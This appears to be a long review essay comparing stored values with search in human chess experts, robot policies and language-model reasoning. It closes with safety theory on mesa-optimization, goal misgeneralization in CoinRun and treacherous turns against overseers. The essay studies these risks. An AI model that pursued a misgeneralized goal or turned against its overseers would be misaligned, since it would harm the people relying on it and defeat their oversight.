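The study was originally designed to test whether heavy drinkers depend more on stored predictions than light drinkers do, but the two groups did not differ. When the task took place in a virtual bar, both groups seemed to rely more on ordinary stored values, so the balance between strategies can shift with the setting.

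### What chess masters remember

These laboratory tasks take a few minutes to learn, whereas chess players practise for years. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether this practice mainly improves players' search or their recognition of familiar positions.

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and searched no deeper, but were much better at picking the right moves to examine. Masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, and added positions with the pieces on random squares.

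| Pieces placed correctly after five seconds | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle games (24–26 pieces) | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Real endgames (12–15 pieces) | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Random positions | fewer than 4 | fewer than 4 | fewer than 4 |

The master's advantage disappeared on random boards, so it did not come from a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, a player who remembers 20 pieces must be storing four or five in each. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed how the players put the pieces back and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks.

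Remembering whole games does not explain the result. The master recognized four of nine further positions but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%).

Three players is a very small sample, and later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage on random positions. The larger problem is that a memory test does not involve choosing a move, so it shows that masters store patterns but not that those patterns also suggest good moves.

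### Recognition and search under time pressure

Time limits offer a way to test that claim, because search takes longer than recognition.

| | Recognition account | Search account |
|---|---|---|
| What practice mainly adds | patterns that bring good moves to mind | deeper search and better judgement of the positions it reaches |
| Effect of a short time limit on an expert | small | large |
| Experts' lead over novices when time is short | mostly remains | shrinks |

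Gobet and Simon (1996) studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. He had far less time per move than in a tournament, yet he played only slightly below his usual strength. When they later added four more matches, his median performance was 2682 Elo, while his tournament rating in that period was mostly between 2700 and 2800. They concluded that recognition contributes much more than search to play at this level.

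The inference has several weaknesses. The middle half of Kasparov's match results spanned about 200 points, so a small drop would be hard to detect. Chabris and Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters made more and larger errors in rapid games than in slow ones. They argued that chunks of a few pieces are too small to single out a particular move. An expert may also search faster than other players, so having little time does not rule out search.

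Recognition theorists accept that chess masters search. In *Pattern recognition makes search possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) reply to the psychologist Dennis Holding, who explained chess skill mainly by search. They argue that recognition supplies the few moves worth searching. AlphaZero's policy network does the same for its tree search.

Online games provide much more data. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compared about 25,000 moves that people made in two frequent positions on Lichess. In one position, Stockfish chose the same move whether it searched one step or 15 steps deep, so planning ahead offered no benefit. In the other, the deeper search found a different move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

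In games with longer time limits, people thought for longer, particularly in the second position. They also found better moves in that position, up to a point, but not in the first. Weak players gained most, but strong players had less room to improve because they already chose well in the fastest games. The recognition account predicts that strong players will choose well quickly, but a very quick search would produce the same result. Kuperwajs and colleagues also cite older chess studies in which disrupting search hurt experts more than novices. Their own comparison covers only two positions, and players chose their own time limits, so people in fast and slow games may have differed in other ways.

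People can also match the depth of their planning to the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants had to collect gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time was enough for some puzzles, but others needed planning up to eight gems ahead to avoid a dead end. Participants tended to start with a plan about as deep as the puzzle required.

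### Planning depth rises with practice

De Groot could compare only what players reported thinking. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues used the moves people chose to estimate how far ahead they planned. In the game they used, which has simple rules, two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. It has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, enough to allow deep planning.

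Their computer model of a player does the following:

1. It scores a position by adding up weights for features such as three pieces in a row.
2. It grows a search tree along the most promising line and drops moves that score badly.
3. On each move, it overlooks some features at random, as a distracted person might.

The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best sequence of moves in the fitted model's search tree. The model predicted about 41% of people's moves exactly, and the squares it searched corresponded fairly well to the squares people looked at (a correlation of 0.54).

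Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, even though they played faster. They gained 90 Elo points, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The feature weights, the model's version of stored values, did not improve.

The weights did improve among 1,000 users of a mobile app, who began with worse ones. Over 100 games, these users also overlooked fewer features and planned about 0.9 moves deeper. Practice can therefore improve both the values and the search.

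A memory test with 38 people suggests how better recognition could lead to deeper search. Better players were better at reconstructing exactly the features that the model uses to judge positions. Seeing these features more clearly could let them evaluate more positions per second and so search deeper. If so, it is hard to credit their skill to either recognition or search alone.

Neither account fully predicts the effect of time pressure. When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they searched deeper with more time but did not play better. By the model's estimates, people with 20 seconds overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search.

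The absolute depths of four to six moves are probably too high, because the fitted model often goes on searching after its decision has settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower estimates, but both versions show depth increasing with practice. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept the increase but describe the game as relatively simple. Chess has many more patterns to learn, and van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect experts to gain more from stored knowledge there.

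### How far the comparison with networks goes

Brains use both stored knowledge and search, and the mix depends on how much energy search takes and how much practice the knowledge takes. As *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* points out, brains run on much less energy than modern AI systems, and expert players are thought to examine far fewer positions. People also get far less practice. The ChessBench network learned from positions in 10 million games, which would take someone playing ten games a day about 2,700 years. In Jones's experiments with Hex, more training reduced the search needed to reach a given strength, so human experts may need search partly because they can play so few games.

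A brain can also spend ten minutes on a hard position and one second on an easy one, unlike a network that makes a single pass. Search may therefore be worthwhile for a person even where a large network could manage without it. A program with an explicit model need not have the same difficulty with changed routes that people do.

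## What robots and language models compute before they act

Many robots controlled by large neural networks act without looking ahead, while many language models write pages of reasoning before they answer. This contrast is weak evidence about which tasks need search, because the systems differ in many ways and developers choose designs for speed and cost as well as ability. A robot arm may need new commands many times a second, while someone who asks a language model for a proof can wait a minute. The most informative comparisons use the same trained network and vary only how much it computes before acting.

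### Robot policies that only react

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a large network that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the juice in the basket", and outputs a short block of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new images and runs the network again. The network learns mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations. It normally has no value function, and it does not predict a chunk's effects.

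Developers put much of their effort into making these policies faster. *CF-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that builds each chunk in two refinement steps, compared with ten for π0.5, an established policy. This shortens a full decision from 71 milliseconds to 50, so the robot can correct its course 20 times a second instead of 14. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks with household objects, the faster policy succeeded 96.5% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 95.7% of the time, which shows that a purely reactive policy can do very well on such tasks.

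### Adding search and values to a robot policy

In *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search*, Neary, Younis and colleagues (2025) added tree search to a weaker policy, Octo, without retraining it. Their method, VLAPS, works like this:

1. Octo proposes a chunk, and the search samples similar chunks from a library of about 2,000.
2. A simulator carries out the sampled chunks, and each result becomes a new branch of the tree.
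3. From each new state, the simulator lets Octo continue on its own to see whether it completes the task.
4. The search stops at the first simulated success. If it finds none, the robot carries out the chunk that the search tried most often and searches again.

With Octo fully trained, VLAPS raised the success rate on four of LIBERO's five groups of tasks and left the fifth unchanged. On the group of ten long tasks, success rose from 63% to 84%, but successful episodes took an average of 58 seconds to run instead of 21, and failed searches ran for the full ten minutes allowed. Search helped mostly by avoiding small errors, such as dropping an object. It could not make up for a policy that had learned almost nothing. Early in training, Octo scored at most 3% on any group, and VLAPS scored between 0% and 24%.

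VLAPS has no learned value function, so it depends heavily on which actions Octo favours. Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) added one in *V-VLAPS*. They ran Octo on the tasks without search and trained a small network to predict the outcome from Octo's internal activations. The target was $0.99^k$ if Octo succeeded $k$ decisions later and 0 if it failed, so training used no bootstrapping. The search then favoured chunks that led to states with high values.

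| LIBERO tasks | No search | Search, 10 minutes | Search with values, 10 minutes | Search, 30 minutes | Search with values, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 37% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| Spatial | 81% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Goal | 88% | 92% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Ten long tasks | 38% | 77% | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| Sample of 90 varied tasks | 57% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| Average | 60.2% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 91.6% |

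Each time limit applies to a whole episode. Search accounts for most of the improvement. The values added nothing on average with the ten-minute limit, and with the thirty-minute limit they added 16 successes over 500 episodes, a difference that could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues did not test choosing greedily by the values alone, so the results do not show whether the values could have replaced the search.

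On the three hardest object tasks, most failures under the ten-minute limit happened because the search ran out of time before choosing even the first chunk. In those searches, the predicted values were all between −0.01 and 0.02, too close together to guide the choice. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the distance from the goal. Discounting alone is an unlikely cause, because a success would have to be about 390 decisions away to be worth only 0.02, and simulated attempts stopped after 300 steps. The values are more likely low because Octo, acting alone, rarely succeeds from these states. Training on episodes that used search might therefore help, and Ren and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

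In both studies, the search used the same simulator that tested the robot, so its predictions were exact. A physical robot would have to plan with an imperfect model, and it could rarely wait ten minutes before acting. *VLA-Reasoner* (2025) reports tests of tree search both in simulation and on real robots. In simulation, the search raised the success rate of another policy, OpenVLA, from 76% to 81% on LIBERO.

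Better training may achieve as much as search on these tasks. CF-VLA reached 96.5% without search, while Octo reached 91.6% with values and up to thirty minutes of search. But the two systems have different networks and training, and may not have been tested on the same tasks, so the comparison cannot show how much search CF-VLA's training replaced.

A robot can also compute for longer without simulating anything. *MPCoT* (2026) describes a policy that develops several lines of reasoning as internal activations instead of text. It completed five instructions in a row 89.4% of the time and took 38 milliseconds per decision. A version that wrote its reasoning in words succeeded 88.4% of the time and took 135 milliseconds. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 perceived and planned better when asked to reason before each action,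 but did worse at precise actions such as alignment.

### Written reasoning before an answer

A language model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so any text it writes before the answer adds computation at decision time. As in the circuit-evaluation task, the extra computation need not be search, but a model that tries three openings to a proof and keeps the best is searching. The text is an unreliable record of what the network computes, since a model can reach a right answer after writing wrong reasoning.

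Many models let the user switch written reasoning off, so the same weights can be compared with and without it. However, this setting rarely removes all written reasoning. *HyperThink* (2026) points out that an answer given with reasoning off can still contain step-by-step work. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Flash could only reduce its reasoning to a minimum, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not do even that. The comparisons may therefore understate how much written reasoning matters.

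Reasoning improves results in contest mathematics. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, solved 63.1% of problems with reasoning on and 19.3% with it off. Reasoning also helps in games. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on three games, and reasoning raised their win rates by about 51, 28 and 27 percentage points. Reasoning doesn't always help on simple tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual letters, it made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four tasks the model already did almost perfectly, and it made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes.

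In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning helps with planning puzzles. They asked questions whose answers a program can check, such as which actions are possible now or which facts could ever become true. Qwen3.5-27B answered 47.8% correctly when it replied directly and 62.0% when it reasoned first. It scored only 53.6% when it kept files listing the states it had visited, the states it still had to explore and its dead ends, much as a search program does.

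Reasoning helped mainly with the effects of single actions. On the quarter of the questions that depended most on exploring the whole space of possible states, the model scored about 5% with ordinary reasoning and 1% with the files. Huang and colleagues then tested where the difficulty lay, using questions about which facts can ever become true:

| What the model received or did | Correct answers |
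|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 56.9% |
| Wrote its own search program, which a computer ran | 35.4% |
| Received a partial list of reachable facts | 36.9% |
| Received the complete list | 70.0% |

The model was better at using the results of a search than at carrying one out. Its programs usually failed because they described the puzzle wrongly. Across all the tasks, the model answered correctly whenever its program listed the states correctly. These results come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger models may search more reliably.

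*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found little sign that a language model's written reasoning copies a plan the network had already made. Probes like those used on chess networks could seldom predict the final answer confidently until the reasoning was nearly finished.

### Training the reasoning away

Expert iteration trains a network to predict the result of a search, and developers have tried to train networks to predict the result of written reasoning in the same way. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts from 2022 to 2024 in which developers usually preserved accuracy on familiar problems but did not test whether it carried over to others.

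Kalwar and colleagues used two copies of the same model. The teacher receives a problem and some or all of the written reasoning that led to the right answer. The student receives only the problem and writes a response, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The student learns to give the solution straight away if the teacher received all of the reasoning, or to start from the 70% point if the teacher received the first 70%.

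Researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately on school mathematics and on graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. The training graphs needed three or four colours, and the harder graphs needed six.

| Test | Reasoning off, untrained | Reasoning on, untrained | Trained to skip 70% | Trained to skip all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
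| Contest mathematics | 18.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| Graph colouring | 29.2% | 91.9% | 97.5% | 11.5% |
| Harder graph colouring | 13.7% | 45.4% | 79.5% | 10.5% |

In school mathematics, the fully trained student model kept about two thirds of the benefit of reasoning while writing about an eighth as much text. It still wrote about 300 tokens per problem, enough for a few steps of working. None of the benefit carried over to contest problems.

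Skipping part of the reasoning worked much better on graph colouring, where the student outperformed its teacher. A likely explanation is that the teacher gave better guidance when it started from a line of reasoning that had already succeeded. Practice at graph colouring does not explain the result, because a student trained on the same graphs with no reasoning hidden scored only 46.7% on the harder ones.

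Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a model cannot fully absorb the reasoning needed for graph colouring, but their own results contradict this for familiar graphs. When they used ordinary fine-tuning to train the student on the teacher's finished solutions, it coloured 88.7% of new graphs of the familiar kind and wrote only 68 tokens for each, barely more than the solution itself. So the network could learn to answer without written reasoning, and the failure in the table came from the training method. However, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 11.4% on the harder graphs, and it could no longer solve school mathematics at all.

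When training is reported as successful, the length of the model's answers should also be checked. Adhinarta and colleagues studied a method that trains a student with reasoning off to imitate a teacher with reasoning on. Qwen3-8B's score in contest mathematics rose from 19.3% to between 33% and 45%, depending on what the teacher had seen. But across the Qwen3 models they tested, responses became 2.7 to 5.8 times longer, because the student had learned to reason in the space meant for the answer. Many responses contained a full line of reasoning, then the marker that normally closes a reasoning block, then a tidy solution.

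Shortening the reasoning seems to generalize better than removing it. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training models to answer from reasoning that stops partway. The models improved most when their reasoning was kept short, and they also improved on benchmarks they had not trained on.

### Stored skills for language-model agents

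An agent built on a language model can also save work by storing a procedure, called a skill. A skill is usually a file of written instructions, sometimes with program code, that the agent opens when a task requires it. An option in reinforcement learning chooses actions itself, but with most of these skills the model still has to read the instructions and decide what to do.

Good instructions can make an agent more successful without making it cheaper to run. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports that a human-curated skill, or set of instructions, raised a small model's success rate from 26.7% to 42.5% over 40 tasks, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Shortening the skill did not reduce the cost of running the agent.

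Writing a skill, like training a network to replace search, is worthwhile only if each use saves something and there are enough uses to make up for the initial work. In *EvoClawBench* (2026), agents scored about 80% on 12 tasks with skills they had written themselves and 81% without them. Using a skill took more tokens and cost more than working directly, so reuse could not recover the tokens and money spent writing it. The agents saved time overall, but only after 9 to 14 uses. Soar had a similar utility problem.

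A skill may help an agent for reasons other than its content. On four of the EvoClawBench tasks, agents scored 54% without a skill, 58% with one they had written and 74% with an empty skill file. Four tasks are too few to trust the exact figures, but anyone who compared only the first two conditions would have attributed the improvement to the written instructions.

Skills save the most in model fees when a program can run them without the model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports tests of three such skills for robots, including stacking bowls and placing a phone on a stand. A language model wrote each skill once, and the researchers then froze the skill. With no language model running, the skills succeeded in 148 of 150 episodes with new arrangements of the objects. When a cheap model from another family used the skills after reading only their descriptions, it succeeded in 147 and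 usually needed just one or two decisions per episode. The tests included no new tasks, which would require a model to write more skills.

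## If the search happened in training, is the agent still an optimizer?

A robot skill can run without the language model that wrote it, but it works because the model planned the steps beforehand. Learned values are similar, since training has already compared the long-run results of many choices. It matters whether an agent that relies on learned values still counts as an optimizer, because safety arguments about systems that search may not apply to an agent that only looks up what training found.

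### Three agents and one definition

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through options using an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't compare options; the person who designed it did the optimizing. AlphaZero is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because its tree search came from its programmers, not from training.

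An agent that takes the action with the highest learned Q-value seems to meet the first part of the definition. The ChessBench program scores every legal move and plays the best one, which amounts to a search one step deep. But an image classifier also scores every possible label and outputs the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues write that image classifiers do not, in general, optimize. They also suggest that a deep Q-network could become an optimizer by learning to run a tree search while computing its Q-values, which seems to imply that picking the highest value is not enough. Programmers also write the step that picks the highest value, so training supplies only the scores.

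The contents of the score matter more than the depth of the search. A plain tree search keeps its objective separate from its knowledge of the rules, so a programmer could change the objective from checkmate to capturing the queen, and the same search would look for ways to do that. A Q-value combines the reward, the effects of actions and the agent's later behaviour in one number, so there is no separate goal to replace. Successor features fall in between. The agent scores its actions using weights that represent the objective separately, but it uses stored predictions instead of working through plans.

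The case for calling a pure policy network an optimizer is weaker. It outputs a probability for each action, and nothing in its design requires it to represent how good an outcome would be. An observer can still infer a goal from its actions, which Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioural objective. But an observer could assign such a goal to any object, even a bottle cap, by defining the goal as behaving the way the object does, so having a behavioural objective doesn't show that the network is an optimizer.

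Networks with internal look-ahead come closer to being optimizers. Leela's policy network may follow only one line of play, which is not enough for a search. The Sokoban network learned to make routes compete, but each route's strength does not measure reward, so it is less clear that the network represents an objective.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* doubts that a yes-or-no answer is useful. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on rules of thumb learned through years of slower search. The essay expects networks to contain a messy mixture of such rules and fragments of search, which grows more powerful as models improve. This fits the chess and Sokoban findings fairly well. But the essay also concludes that current language models already do some mesa-optimization, even though it concedes that the grandmaster is not optimizing during that one second.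 If rules shaped by past search count as mesa-optimization, the term covers nearly every trained network and no longer distinguishes between them.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws the line at when the optimization happens. A direct optimizer works out an answer afresh for each situation $s$:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a R(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ measures how good answer $a$ is. An amortized optimizer instead adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of a network $f_\phi$ until its outputs resemble good answers across a set of training situations $D$. In simplified form,

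$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\bigl[L\bigl(f_\phi(s),\, a^*(s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $L$ measures how far an output is from a good answer. Tree search is direct. Q-learning and policy networks are amortized, although they have to estimate the good answers as they go.

The training data appear only in the second formula, and Millidge's safety claims follow from this. With more computing time, a direct optimizer can find plans unlike anything it has done before. An amortized agent should stay near the behaviour in its data, so its main risk is generalizing badly to new situations. If the data contain nothing dangerous, fitting them better should make the agent safer. Developers could also influence the agent by choosing its data, not just its reward. Millidge is unsure how far this applies to future AI, and expects advanced systems to mix both kinds of optimization.

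Good behaviour in an agent's training data may itself come from powerful optimization. The ChessBench network, for example, learned from Stockfish's evaluations and became a strong player without searching. In expert iteration, each round of search produces better training data than the last, so staying near the data does not limit an agent to a fixed level of ability. An agent that learns by reinforcement can also use extra computing power to gather more experience. Checking such an agent's data to keep it safe could then be as hard as checking the plans of a direct optimizer.

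The claim also fits imitation better than value learning. An agent that imitates tends to do what is common in its data, while an agent with learned values chooses the action it rates highest, so it can depart from the data. Q-learning, for example, can join parts of several recordings into a route that nobody recorded, or choose a rare action because the network overrates it.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of optimization after training. Neary and colleagues added tree search to the robot policy Octo without changing the network. A simpler example is a language model paired with a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The developer can train the language model to produce answers that score well, which is amortized optimization, or have it write 100 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimization. Both methods can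 exploit the same errors in the reward model. A safety argument that depends on the network being amortized must therefore cover whatever users build around the network.

Millidge thought today's networks would have difficulty running a powerful optimizer internally, because they take a fixed number of steps and cannot branch as a tree search does. Critics replied that nobody knows what a fixed-depth network can do. One reader commenting on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites a 2022 experiment by Garg and colleagues, in which a 12-layer transformer was given a few examples of an unknown function and predicted further values. It was about as accurate as a small network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers cannot run 5,000 such steps in sequence, so the transformer must have used some shortcut. The result shows that a fixed-depth network can match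 the output of a long optimization on some problems, but not that the network optimizes in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

The idea that bad generalization will be predictable has less support. Researchers can forecast how a larger network will perform on data like its training data, but those forecasts may not hold in unfamiliar situations. KataGo was already far stronger than any human when researchers discovered that it misjudged circular groups.

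### Selection and control

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that "optimization" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try many options, evaluate each one and output the best. Only the final output matters, and trying one option does not change how good the others are. A control process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile follows a single path, and every turn affects which turns it can make next.

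A controller does not have to use selection. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing plans. A plant achieves much more complicated results without an explicit target. A guided missile may use a simple model of its target's movement, yet calculate its course from a formula instead of comparing possible courses. A chess program with tree search is also a controller, because it cannot take back moves in a real game, but it uses selection to choose each move.

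In these terms, an agent that acts greedily on learned values is a controller built by a selection process. Training tried many settings of the network, repeatedly changing them in directions that improved the results. The finished agent gets one attempt at each task. This description is better than simply asking whether value-based agents are optimizers, because it separates how the agent was made from how it acts.

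Demski objects that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection, so it leaves out controllers that could powerfully pursue a bad goal. An agent without search is less likely to plan a treacherous turn, where it behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers. But it could still be badly misaligned in other ways. Demski later suggested the term "mesa-controller" for any learned system that effectively steers towards a goal, whether it uses search, direct calculation or a table of memorized actions.

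A searcher with the wrong objective can find new ways to achieve it, whereas a table contains only what training put there. Training can still store good ways to achieve a goal it never rewarded if, throughout training, the same actions serve both that goal and the rewarded one.

### A wrong goal without a planner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this result in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agents were ordinary networks that saw only the screen and had no planner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

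Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. The reward was correct, and the levels varied enough to teach general skills. But the coin's position never changed, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

These agents learned by PPO, a standard method that trains a policy network (the actor) with the help of a value function (the critic). Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images with and without a coin. It gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the coin made no detectable difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed them would have stopped there, but the actor walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. A single training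 run had produced two different wrong goals, one in the critic's values and one in the actor's policy.

The result also fits Millidge's claim that amortized agents stay near their training behaviour. The CoinRun agent missed the coin because it kept running right, as it had in training.

Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and their experiments do not test for mesa-optimization. They did not rule out some search inside the networks, but running right requires hardly any. They define goal-directedness by behaviour, so a policy can qualify without being an optimizer internally. A policy qualifies if an agent pursuing some goal would be more likely to produce the observed path than a device following fixed rules would. In a small grid, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a policy that went to the goal's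 old location, and 7% to one that got stuck after its starting position changed.

The same study found other kinds of wrong goal:

- Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went for the gem 89% of the time, leaving out cases where the red line was in the way.
- Agents that earned rewards for opening chests had trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Some even tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what they were carrying.

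More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. The mazes in Langosco and colleagues' study required more variation. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using its location as a guide until the cheese was placed across quite a large area in training. Developers also have to know which feature to vary, which is easy with a single coin but much harder in a complicated task.

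Later tests show that a success rate can easily hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary trained agent collected 59.13% of the moved coins, but a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without rewards, did turn back for coins.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved its results, but with methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggest that the internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, adding a search over that state would not have fixed the goal, because the search could not have identified which plans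 reach the coin.

### When circumstances change

The grid from the first section shows how old values can fail. Suppose cell A stops giving a reward and becomes an ordinary cell. The agent knows the new rules but keeps its old values, so it walks to A as before. From there, moving to any neighbour appears to be worth 0.9 × 22.0 = 19.8. Bumping into the top edge loses the agent a point but keeps it in a cell it still values at 24.4, so bumping appears to be worth −1 + 0.9 × 24.4 = 20.96. The agent therefore bumps into the edge forever. An agent that looked three actions ahead and counted only actual rewards would leave for B.

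If the objective is wrong, the same flexibility can do harm. Suppose A is still worth 10 points to the agent, but the designers now want the agent to stay away from A and build a wall that has a gap in it. An agent that searches with the new map finds the gap. An agent that uses its old values may hover on the side of the wall away from A, because it learned those values on an open grid. Hubinger and colleagues expect that an agent that computes its actions directly from its objective should pursue that objective more reliably when conditions change.

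A learned policy and a searcher differ in degree. CoinRun agents got past new arrangements of enemies and obstacles because their training had included thousands of others. With enough variety in training, a learned policy can pursue a wrong goal almost as robustly as a searcher, at least under the kinds of change it has practised. Under other kinds of change, its behaviour is more likely to break down or split between several goals, as the actor and critic did at the wall. Such failures may limit the damage, though a stuck robot or an erratic vehicle can also be dangerous.

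An inspector would look for different things in the two agents. A hand-written search keeps a list of the plans it considered and their scores, and its objective may be a few lines of code that someone can read or replace. But in AlphaZero, most of each score comes from a learned value network, so the list shows which moves scored highest without fully explaining why. A search that developed inside a network would be even harder to read. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that there would be no clear warning sign, and that a language model would use different internal circuits for chess and Go even though one search algorithm could play both.

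Learned values don't include a list of plans to inspect, but they are easy to query. Langosco and colleagues found out what their critic had missed by showing it images with and without a coin. Interpreting the results is harder. A high value for holding a key could mean that the agent has learned to value keys themselves, that it expects to open a chest, or that the estimate is wrong. The inspector has to work out which changes to the situation would distinguish these explanations, then test them. The inspector also has to check that the agent acts on its values, since the CoinRun actor did not follow its critic.

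### What moves into training

It is partly true that learned values only move optimization from the moment of action into training. Training compares long futures and stores the result as values or a policy. Hubinger and colleagues expect more of this when training penalizes slow computation, because it then favors networks that use rules worked out in advance over networks that search. Training also stores any mistake about the goal, as in CoinRun, where the agent learned an effective way to reach the wrong place.

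An agent that acts on stored values still lacks some of a searcher's abilities. A searcher with a correct model can adapt at once to a new objective or a changed map, while stored values, even goal-conditioned ones, cover only the goals and changes that training prepared them for. A searcher can also spend longer on a hard decision and can discover that a value is wrong before acting on it.
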